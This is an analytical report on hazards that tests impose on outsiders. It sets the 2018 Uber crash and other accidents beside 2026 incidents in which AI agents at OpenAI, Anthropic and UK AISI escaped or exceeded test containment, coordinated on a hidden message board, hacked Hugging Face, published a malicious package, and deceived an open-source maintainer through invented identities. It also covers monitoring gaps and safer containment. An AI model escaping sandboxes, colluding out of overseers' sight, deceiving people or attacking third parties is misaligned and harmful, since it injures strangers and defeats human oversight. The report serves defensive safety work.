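At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

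The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. At the system's maximum braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped in about 28 metres once the brakes had taken full effect.

The system never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking into the car's path.

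At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger while the human operator took over, but it gave her no warning. After the delay, it could brake hard only to prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. If a crash was unavoidable, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

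The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set these to switch off whenever its self-driving system was driving. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, which made testing on public roads more dangerous.

That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down about six seconds before the crash. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road.

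The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for failing to plan for it. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage.

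The NTSB listed other contributing factors: Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk and had taken drugs that can impair judgement, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests. These factors don't excuse the weakness in Uber's system, since people often cross roads outside crosswalks.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's warning and braking systems on during tests. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could therefore have tested with at least some of these protections from the start.

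In many AI tests, testers likewise turn off a model's safeguards and expect staff or software to intervene if something goes wrong. A person who has watched thousands of harmless runs may become as inattentive as Uber's operator, especially when working alone.

### What the cases share, and where the comparisons fail

In all these cases, someone knew about the weak point before anyone was hurt. Plank had reported possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud, the organisations at Pirbright had discussed the pipes, and Uber knew its system had limitations. But no rule forced them to stop and deal with the problem before going on. The bystanders knew much less. A farmer in Surrey could not inspect Merial's drains, and Herzberg could not have known that the approaching Volvo would not brake as an ordinary one might.

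The comparison with nuclear testing is limited because fallout follows the same physics every time, whereas a new AI model may behave differently from the last one. After the Bravo test, scientists could measure later explosions and correct their forecasts, but AI testers cannot rely on old corrections in the same way. Many AI tests also need not release anything, whereas a large nuclear explosion at ground level always produces fallout.

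Pirbright was a research and production site, so the escape there did not come from a single planned test. A virus can also multiply inside any suitable animal, and nobody can quickly change the animals to stop it, whereas an AI agent needs computers, whose owners can disconnect them or repair the flaw it used. But an agent might search for a way out, while a virus does not search for a leaking pipe. Laboratories also have years of accident reports to learn from, and AI testers have very few.

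The car comparison is misleading about which protections testers can keep. Uber could test its driving system with Volvo's emergency braking available, but a tester who wants to know what a model can do without its misuse filters has to remove them. A closer equivalent of the brakes is a monitor that blocks an agent's commands before they reach anyone outside the test, which testers can often keep running. A test car also endangers only the people near it on the road, while an agent with internet access can endanger people far away.

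## What happened when AI tests reached outsiders in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents in safety tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI acted against outsiders' systems. All the tests measured hacking ability, with the usual misuse filters switched off. OpenAI's agents broke through their containment, Anthropic did not know that its containment was missing, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access open.

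Most information about these cases comes from the testers themselves: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, the accounts Anthropic gave in July and revised in September, and UK AISI's incident report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | Four tests, the earliest in January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
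| Intended containment | Sandboxes without direct internet access, with agents isolated from one another | Sandboxes without internet access | Sandboxes closed to the institute's other systems but open to the internet |
| Cause | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a service inside the research environment | A wrong setting left the internet connection open | The institute allowed internet access and had no live monitoring built for the test |
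| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user of an unnamed storage platform | Three organisations in the first three cases found, 15 systems that ran a malicious program, and third parties in the fourth case | Maintainers of an open-source project and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July |
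| Known harm | Stolen credentials, private data and private code | Stolen credentials and user data, and deleted records | No resulting real-world harm found, though some actions had limited effects |

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But the agents could download software packages from a service inside the company's research environment, and that service had its own internet connection. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the service to get online. They also turned it into a message board for exchanging information.

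METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes the scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can also use.

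When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went along because they expected it to help the other agents. A few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI also reports that some agents tried to stop the transfer of private data.

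OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

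The investigators' figures are estimates. Three people spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and had to have AI agents read much of the material, though they found the agents' judgement unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the test agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a copy of the board.

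Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. According to OpenAI, they took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They proposed a change to one of the private repositories, but the change never reached a released product. They also took over a Modal customer's application, used it to launch further attacks, and stored stolen material in an account at another company. The owners of these accounts had no connection with OpenAI's test.

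Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to start investigating. By then, OpenAI's AI agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July, the two companies compared notes and found that credentials the agents held matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI learned from this match that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a week after they had lost access.

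### The warnings that OpenAI had

As at Pirbright, people inside the organisation had seen the weak point before it harmed anyone outside. The first sign came on 8 May, during training, when an agent could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to get online through the package service but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file, and more agents soon found such notes and added their own.

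On 13 May, two months before the July attack, an OpenAI agent used an outsider's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. OpenAI had allowed that run limited internet access, and it treats the episode as separate from the attack.

By 26 May, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know about the board or understand its significance.

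A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to leave messages for each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and found that someone had gained administrator access. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

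The advice of 27 June is hard to defend, because the responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and probing the network. However, they had not seen an attack on an outsider, and the signs are clearer in hindsight. The repairs of early July had a similar weakness, because OpenAI closed particular holes and then restarted agents that had spent weeks looking for such holes.

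Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, but in its blog post of the same day it concedes that they "should have".

OpenAI also had programs that read agents' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It used them for much of its training and for most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

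### A barrier that was never there

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without bypassing any safeguards because a wrong setting had left the test machines online. All four incidents happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular, and each time the model had been told that it had no internet access.

In one test, Irregular gave its fictional target company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke into it. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

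In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. It had not targeted the company, and anyone who installed the package could have been affected in the same way.

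An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses after it failed to reach its fictional target. It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the remaining incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to search its own records. It began searching on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

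Even that search missed a set of runs with internet access, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until it came to light in August while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious as these four. Receiving no complaints is therefore very weak evidence that a tester's tests have reached no one.

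### Internet access by choice

UK AISI ran the same challenge 122 times across seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. No agent tried to break into the institute's other systems. The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it did not expect them to use that access against real people.

Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Most were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent, which ran on Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code only in a secure environment.

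In UK AISI's test, the agent left messages inviting others working on the same challenge to collaborate, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This was a small version of what happened at OpenAI, carried out through a public website.

The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The team had been relying on general network monitoring that was not designed to track the test.

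UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but the people its agents deceived or pestered lost time, and the institute acknowledges that some attempts came close to succeeding. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when models were weaker, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement soon enough as they improved.

### Tasks that agents could not complete

At all three organisations, some of the agents that reached outsiders had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR reports that ExploitGym's developers think 30% to 40% of its target programs may accidentally be impossible to exploit in the intended way.

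Two of Anthropic's models turned to the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets, and the early Opus 4.6 had no working way to give up. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within its scope.

An impossible task rewards an agent for searching more widely, and the longer it searches, the more likely it is to find something the testers forgot. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. But impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because most of OpenAI's agents never joined the board, and some of UK AISI's agents acted against outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

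### Why the rates cannot be compared

In July, Anthropic counted six runs that had reached outsiders among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI counted ten in 122, or about 8%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a run at UK AISI was almost 2,000 times as likely to reach outsiders as one at Anthropic.

Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, whereas UK AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts. For example, UK AISI would count an agent leaving a public note for other agents, but Anthropic would not.

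Anthropic and UK AISI also divided by different totals. Anthropic's covered many tests in which a model might have been able to get online, while UK AISI's covered a single hard challenge in which every agent had internet access. Anthropic's rate would have been much higher if it had counted only runs of the four faulty tests, but it has not published that number. Adding the January case brings its count to seven runs. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million, but that total includes training records and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The same incidents can therefore produce very different rates, depending on which harmless runs are counted.

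The figure of 8% also conceals large differences between models:

| Model in UK AISI's test | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 44 runs were independent, the true rate could still be nearly 7%.

The incidents were not independent of one another. Some of UK AISI's agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company because they shared a badly named target. At OpenAI, a single message board drew in hundreds of agents. About 700 attackers out of tens of thousands of agents is a few per cent at most, but that rate is a poor guide to the next test, where anywhere from none to all of the agents might find such a board.

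None of these figures shows how often such incidents happen in AI tests in general. Working that out would require a count of all the tests that developers and institutes run, including those whose records nobody has searched. Anthropic's experience suggests that an organisation may find no incidents because it has not looked, or has looked in the wrong place. The figures do show that such incidents have happened in several kinds of test environment.

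### Did the test set-up fail, or did the models?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and set-up around a model, and alignment is how well a model's conduct matches its developers' intentions. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of the testing set-up and its oversight.

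Anthropic had reasons for this view. It had told the models to attack a target, set no limits on where they could look for the flag, and wrongly said they were offline. Test ranges often contain realistic details, so a realistic website did not prove that a model had left the exercise. An employee given the same instructions might also have been confused, at least for a while.

Anthropic also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its target as real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet but rejected it. The newest, the internal research model, stopped. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that these were three isolated incidents in different scenarios and that it would need more tests to be confident.

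By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming two faults in the models' conduct as well as a failure of operational security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it withdrew its July description and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Anthropic's investigators restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. The internal research model usually continued its attack, so Anthropic said its original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Early in the original run, it had written that publishing the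 package would be wrong if the internet was real.

Anthropic now regards Mythos 5's conduct as the most worrying, although Opus 4.7 is older, so these results no longer show a steady improvement from older to newer models. Anthropic has since found better evidence of improvement by putting several models through the same simulated scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot establish what they would do on the real internet.

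Confusion is an even less plausible explanation for the OpenAI case. METR found that the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before doing so. OpenAI blames both misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is evidence against malice, but an agent can also behave badly by caring too little about who gets hurt while it pursues its task.

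UK AISI's evidence is less clear. Its agents deceived people without being told to, but the institute cannot yet say when the agents understood that those people were real.

A fault in the set-up explains how an agent could reach an outsider, and a fault in the model's conduct explains why it then attacked. But the set-up also affects conduct. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that it uses for customers, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Better instructions might well have stopped Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission, but there is less reason to think they would have stopped Mythos 5.

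Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended, and its findings about the models' conduct are consistent with this. OpenAI cannot make the same defence, because it had cut off its agents' direct internet access and lost control because they kept looking for another way out.

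## How much of the risk can containment remove, and what does it cost the test?

Anthropic's and UK AISI's agents reached outsiders through internet connections that the test machines did not need. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, and they still got out. Isolation is therefore the most useful single protection, but anyone testing strong agents needs other protections in case it fails.

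In the autumn of 2026, governments and testers set out what those other protections should be. On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The three agencies want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit wrong settings and security flaws, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) for organisations that test how well AI can hack, sometimes with its safeguards off. UK AISI announced changes to the security of its own tests on 1 October and said that work remained. OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI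 risk* (2026).

### Cutting or narrowing the connection

An agent on a machine with no direct or indirect link to the internet cannot reach an outsider's system. If a test needs an outside service, the tester can block every connection except those on a short allowlist. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for the permitted traffic. They also want operators to give each agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, to use each machine for a single run. Discarding a machine also discards any message an agent has left on it for the next agent. Discarding machines would not have helped at UK AISI, where the agent left its messages on a public website.

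An allowlist can fail if one of the permitted services has a flaw. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service that they were allowed to use. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and says it has designed its network so that breaking into one service is not enough to reach the internet. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer), and a perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster.

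UK AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber ranges by default. It now requires staff to justify that access, and is building finer network controls like those it already used in its other tests.

These measures would not have helped Anthropic unless someone had also checked the connection, because the company thought its test machines were offline. Before each run, staff can try to reach an outside website from the test machine and call off the run if they succeed. Models can also help look for mistakes. In July 2026, UK AISI described an exercise in which it used leading models to search its research platform for wrong settings.

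Testers also have to control what an agent can log in to. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The Australian government recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.

### Clear limits and solvable tasks

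UK AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their internet use within limits. With earlier models, such instructions had not clearly been necessary. A stated scope supplies them and gives monitors a standard for judging the agent's behaviour. The US agencies want operators to define a scope for every agent.

Telling a model what is in scope has almost no downside and might have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined in. The Australian government warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

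UK AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This removes one reason to look for another route, but finding the limit of a model's ability still requires some tasks that an expert can solve and the model can't. Agents therefore need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task seems broken, by rewarding them when they do.

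Cheating is common enough that testers should plan for it. UK AISI reported on 21 July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Four days later, its agents began acting against strangers.

### Watching the run and stopping it

Live monitoring matters most when the other protections have failed. UK AISI's general network monitoring took three days to reveal what its agents were doing. The institute is now introducing monitoring designed for its tests, which can flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

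OpenAI uses programs called classifiers to check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. Likely violations of critical security boundaries then go to staff. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

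The US agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and keeping agents away from the logs. They also suggest placing decoys, called canaries, where no agent should be, so that touching one shows that an agent has left its limits.

The monitors also have to be tested. METR and Redwood Research reported in October finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

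An alarm protects outsiders only if someone stops the run in time. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. A central control can then stop further output from the model within 35 seconds, according to a news account of OpenAI's November post. Even if staff meet these targets, an agent may have about an hour to act. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it.

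Participants at the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. When a single command could hurt someone outside the test, the tester therefore needs a monitor that holds the command until it passes a check. This slows the test and will sometimes block a harmless action.

Staff also need clear authority to stop a run. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents probing the research network and advised that the run could continue. The company is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The US agencies recommend shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. They also want a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails, much as a military range stops firing a laser when it loses communications. The Australian government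 advises testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures.

### Checks before restarting

OpenAI repaired its package service in July and resumed testing, but by 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet. The US agencies recommend that operators go further by rebuilding the affected systems from verified copies, dealing with the flaws the agent used, and confirming that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown controls work. Operators should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should let the work resume only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk, which the operator should record.

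In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, and again had to decide when to restart. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI now runs such exercises continuously.

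These exercises deliberately strain the containment, but passing one doesn't establish a safety margin, because nobody knows how much more strain the next model will put on it. Finding flaws also doesn't show how many remain. Because the exercise is itself hazardous, the US agencies recommend using AI attackers only where actions outside the exercise's scope could not harm critical systems.

### What OpenAI's hindsight figures are worth

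OpenAI has published two estimates of how much its protections would have helped in July. The first, based on a test it built afterwards, is that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a hundredfold reduction would cut the risk over 10,000 independent runs from 63% to about 1%. But OpenAI's agents were not independent. The same reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700, and that might still have been enough, because a single agent had worked out how to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

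The ChatGPT set-up also restores safeguards that testers switch off on purpose. Testers could keep the parts that don't make the model worse at hacking. An instruction to stay within scope might qualify, but a filter that blocks hacking would not.

The second estimate comes from OpenAI, which later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded monitoring system it had in August. The system would have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

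The replay is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved, then tested them on the same events. The next agents may do something the monitors have never encountered. Live agents might also change their behaviour if they noticed the monitoring, which a replay can't test. The replay gives little evidence about false alarms, which matter because staff who receive many of them may dismiss a real alarm. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its repairs work. A replay is still worth doing, because a monitor that misses a known attack is inadequate.

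The September escape is better evidence because OpenAI did not know it was coming. Its monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this was one case, and an escape that the monitors missed might never have been discovered.

A stronger test would have outsiders stage new kinds of escape without telling the people who built the monitors. If the monitors caught all 30 varied attempts, the testers could say with 95% confidence that the monitors would miss no more than about 10% of similar ones. That would be a measured figure, though still far from the goal of one in a million for a firing range.

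Any such result would also go out of date. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the test environment, because agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motives as the agents in July, she expects them to try their hardest to find holes. Her argument applies most to software barriers, which contain flaws that a better hacker can find. It applies less to test machines that are physically disconnected from every other network, but disconnecting them doesn't improve the model's conduct once it leaves the test.

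### What a closed test misses

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that completes a task proves that it can do at least that much, but it is unclear how well the ability carries over to other settings. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

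Isolation makes failure even harder to interpret. A human attacker can look up a manual, download a program or find a leaked password, but an agent in a closed network has these only if the tester supplied them. If the agent fails because it lacks them, the developer might wrongly conclude that the model is too weak to be dangerous and release it with too few safeguards, which could put more people at risk.

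Testers can recover some of what they lose through containment. UK AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but testers can copy many tools and manuals into the sandbox beforehand. Giving agents more computing power also helps. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. But this may also make agents harder to contain, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they reasoned for longer.

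A tester cannot copy the whole internet, with its millions of badly protected machines and people who might open a file from a stranger, so a closed test may understate what an attacker could do. It can also overstate this, because a simulated company with no security staff may be easier to attack than a real one.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows this much might behave well because it expects to be watched, or recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's simulated comparison, the newer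 models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

Isolation therefore weakens tests of what a model tends to do more than it weakens tests of what a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated server has the skill to do so, whether or not it believes the server is real. But its decision to break in is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company.

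### Safer substitutes

A simulated network can stand in for outside people as well as their machines. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. One of the institute's agents had tried to do this to a real project in July. Simulations let testers study this behaviour without exposing a real maintainer and compare models under the same conditions, but the rate they measure is not the rate to expect on the real internet.

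Testers can study escape itself in a similar way. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Testers can do this safely by putting a weaker sandbox inside a stronger one. An agent that gets through the inner barrier has shown skill at escaping. But an agent that fails might still find an unknown flaw in another barrier, so its failure doesn't justify weaker containment.

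Testers can replace the dangerous part of a task with a harmless stand-in that requires similar skill. They can plant a string of text, called a flag, for the model to find in place of a company's secrets, or use a program that only records that it ran in place of one that destroys data. In biology, they can ask for a plan to grow a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one. The more alike the two tasks are, the more the result shows about the dangerous one. If growing the dangerous microbe takes an extra step that the model cannot explain, the test overstates the danger. The test also shows little about whether a model would agree to the dangerous task, because a model that helps with the harmless one may still refuse.

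Testers can also divide a dangerous task into parts and test each separately. METR's phishing experiment, for example, involved researching a student, writing an email, setting up an account and sending the message. A tester could study every step with a fictional student and a mail server inside the sandbox, so that no email reached a stranger.

Results from testing each step of an attack separately are hard to combine. If a model completes each of four steps in 80% of trials, and the steps are independent, it would complete all four in 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, of single attempts. The actual rate may be much higher if the agent can retry failed steps, or lower if it loses track of its plan. Separate tests are most useful when they reveal a step that the attack requires and the model cannot do at all.

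The list of parts also includes only what the testers thought of. Someone breaking down an ExploitGym task in June 2026 could easily have left out the possibility that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. So testers still need some long, unbroken runs, preferably in a simulation, to find behaviour nobody thought to test for.

### Which tests can testers run safely now?

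The risk to outsiders is negligible if a test could hurt them only through several failures at once, and if the tester has evidence that each failure is unlikely. Some common kinds of test already meet this standard.

| Kind of test | Conditions | Is the risk to outsiders negligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions, with no tools | Testers store the answers securely and do not run any code in them | Yes |
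| Experts trying to get past a model's filters, with no tools | The same | Yes |
| Agents on machines with no link to any outside network | Staff verify the isolation and check anything they take out | Yes |
| Strong agents behind a software barrier, including those with an allowlist | Several layers of containment, live monitoring and a tested shutdown | Not yet shown |
| Strong agents with open internet access | Live monitoring that can block commands | No |

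These ratings cover only the risk that the test adds, so they exclude theft of the model, which could happen whatever test the developer runs. Testing a publicly available agent with its normal safeguards on adds little risk, because ordinary users already run the same agent every day. Trials with human participants need separate treatment, because containment cannot keep out the people the test depends on.

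Machines with no outside link are the safest choice for testing agents, but they are inconvenient for large models, which need many computers and regular maintenance. Testers who use software barriers instead are probably much safer than they were in July. But the September escape came two months after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, while it was still strengthening its defences. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a broad review of its models' activity since July. Testers cannot justify calling the remaining risk negligible until outsiders have tested these barriers with methods their builders did not expect.

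When an AI system has open internet access during a test, even a good monitor has to judge every action correctly before it reaches anyone outside the test. The monitor may detect an attack on a server but miss a polite message written to deceive someone. Testers can study much of this behaviour in a simulation first, and save open access for questions they can't answer in a closed test.

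## Which tests need people outside the lab, and what are those people owed?

Testers can use a sealed network to learn whether a model can break into a server. But they need people to learn whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help, whether a stranger would change her mind after talking to it, or what goes wrong when a million people use it in ways nobody planned. Some of these people agree to take part in a test, but others are never asked.

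### Beginners at a laboratory bench

In UK AISI's study, non-experts with access to a model were much more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But carrying out a protocol takes practical skills that a written test doesn't measure, such as keeping cells free of contamination.

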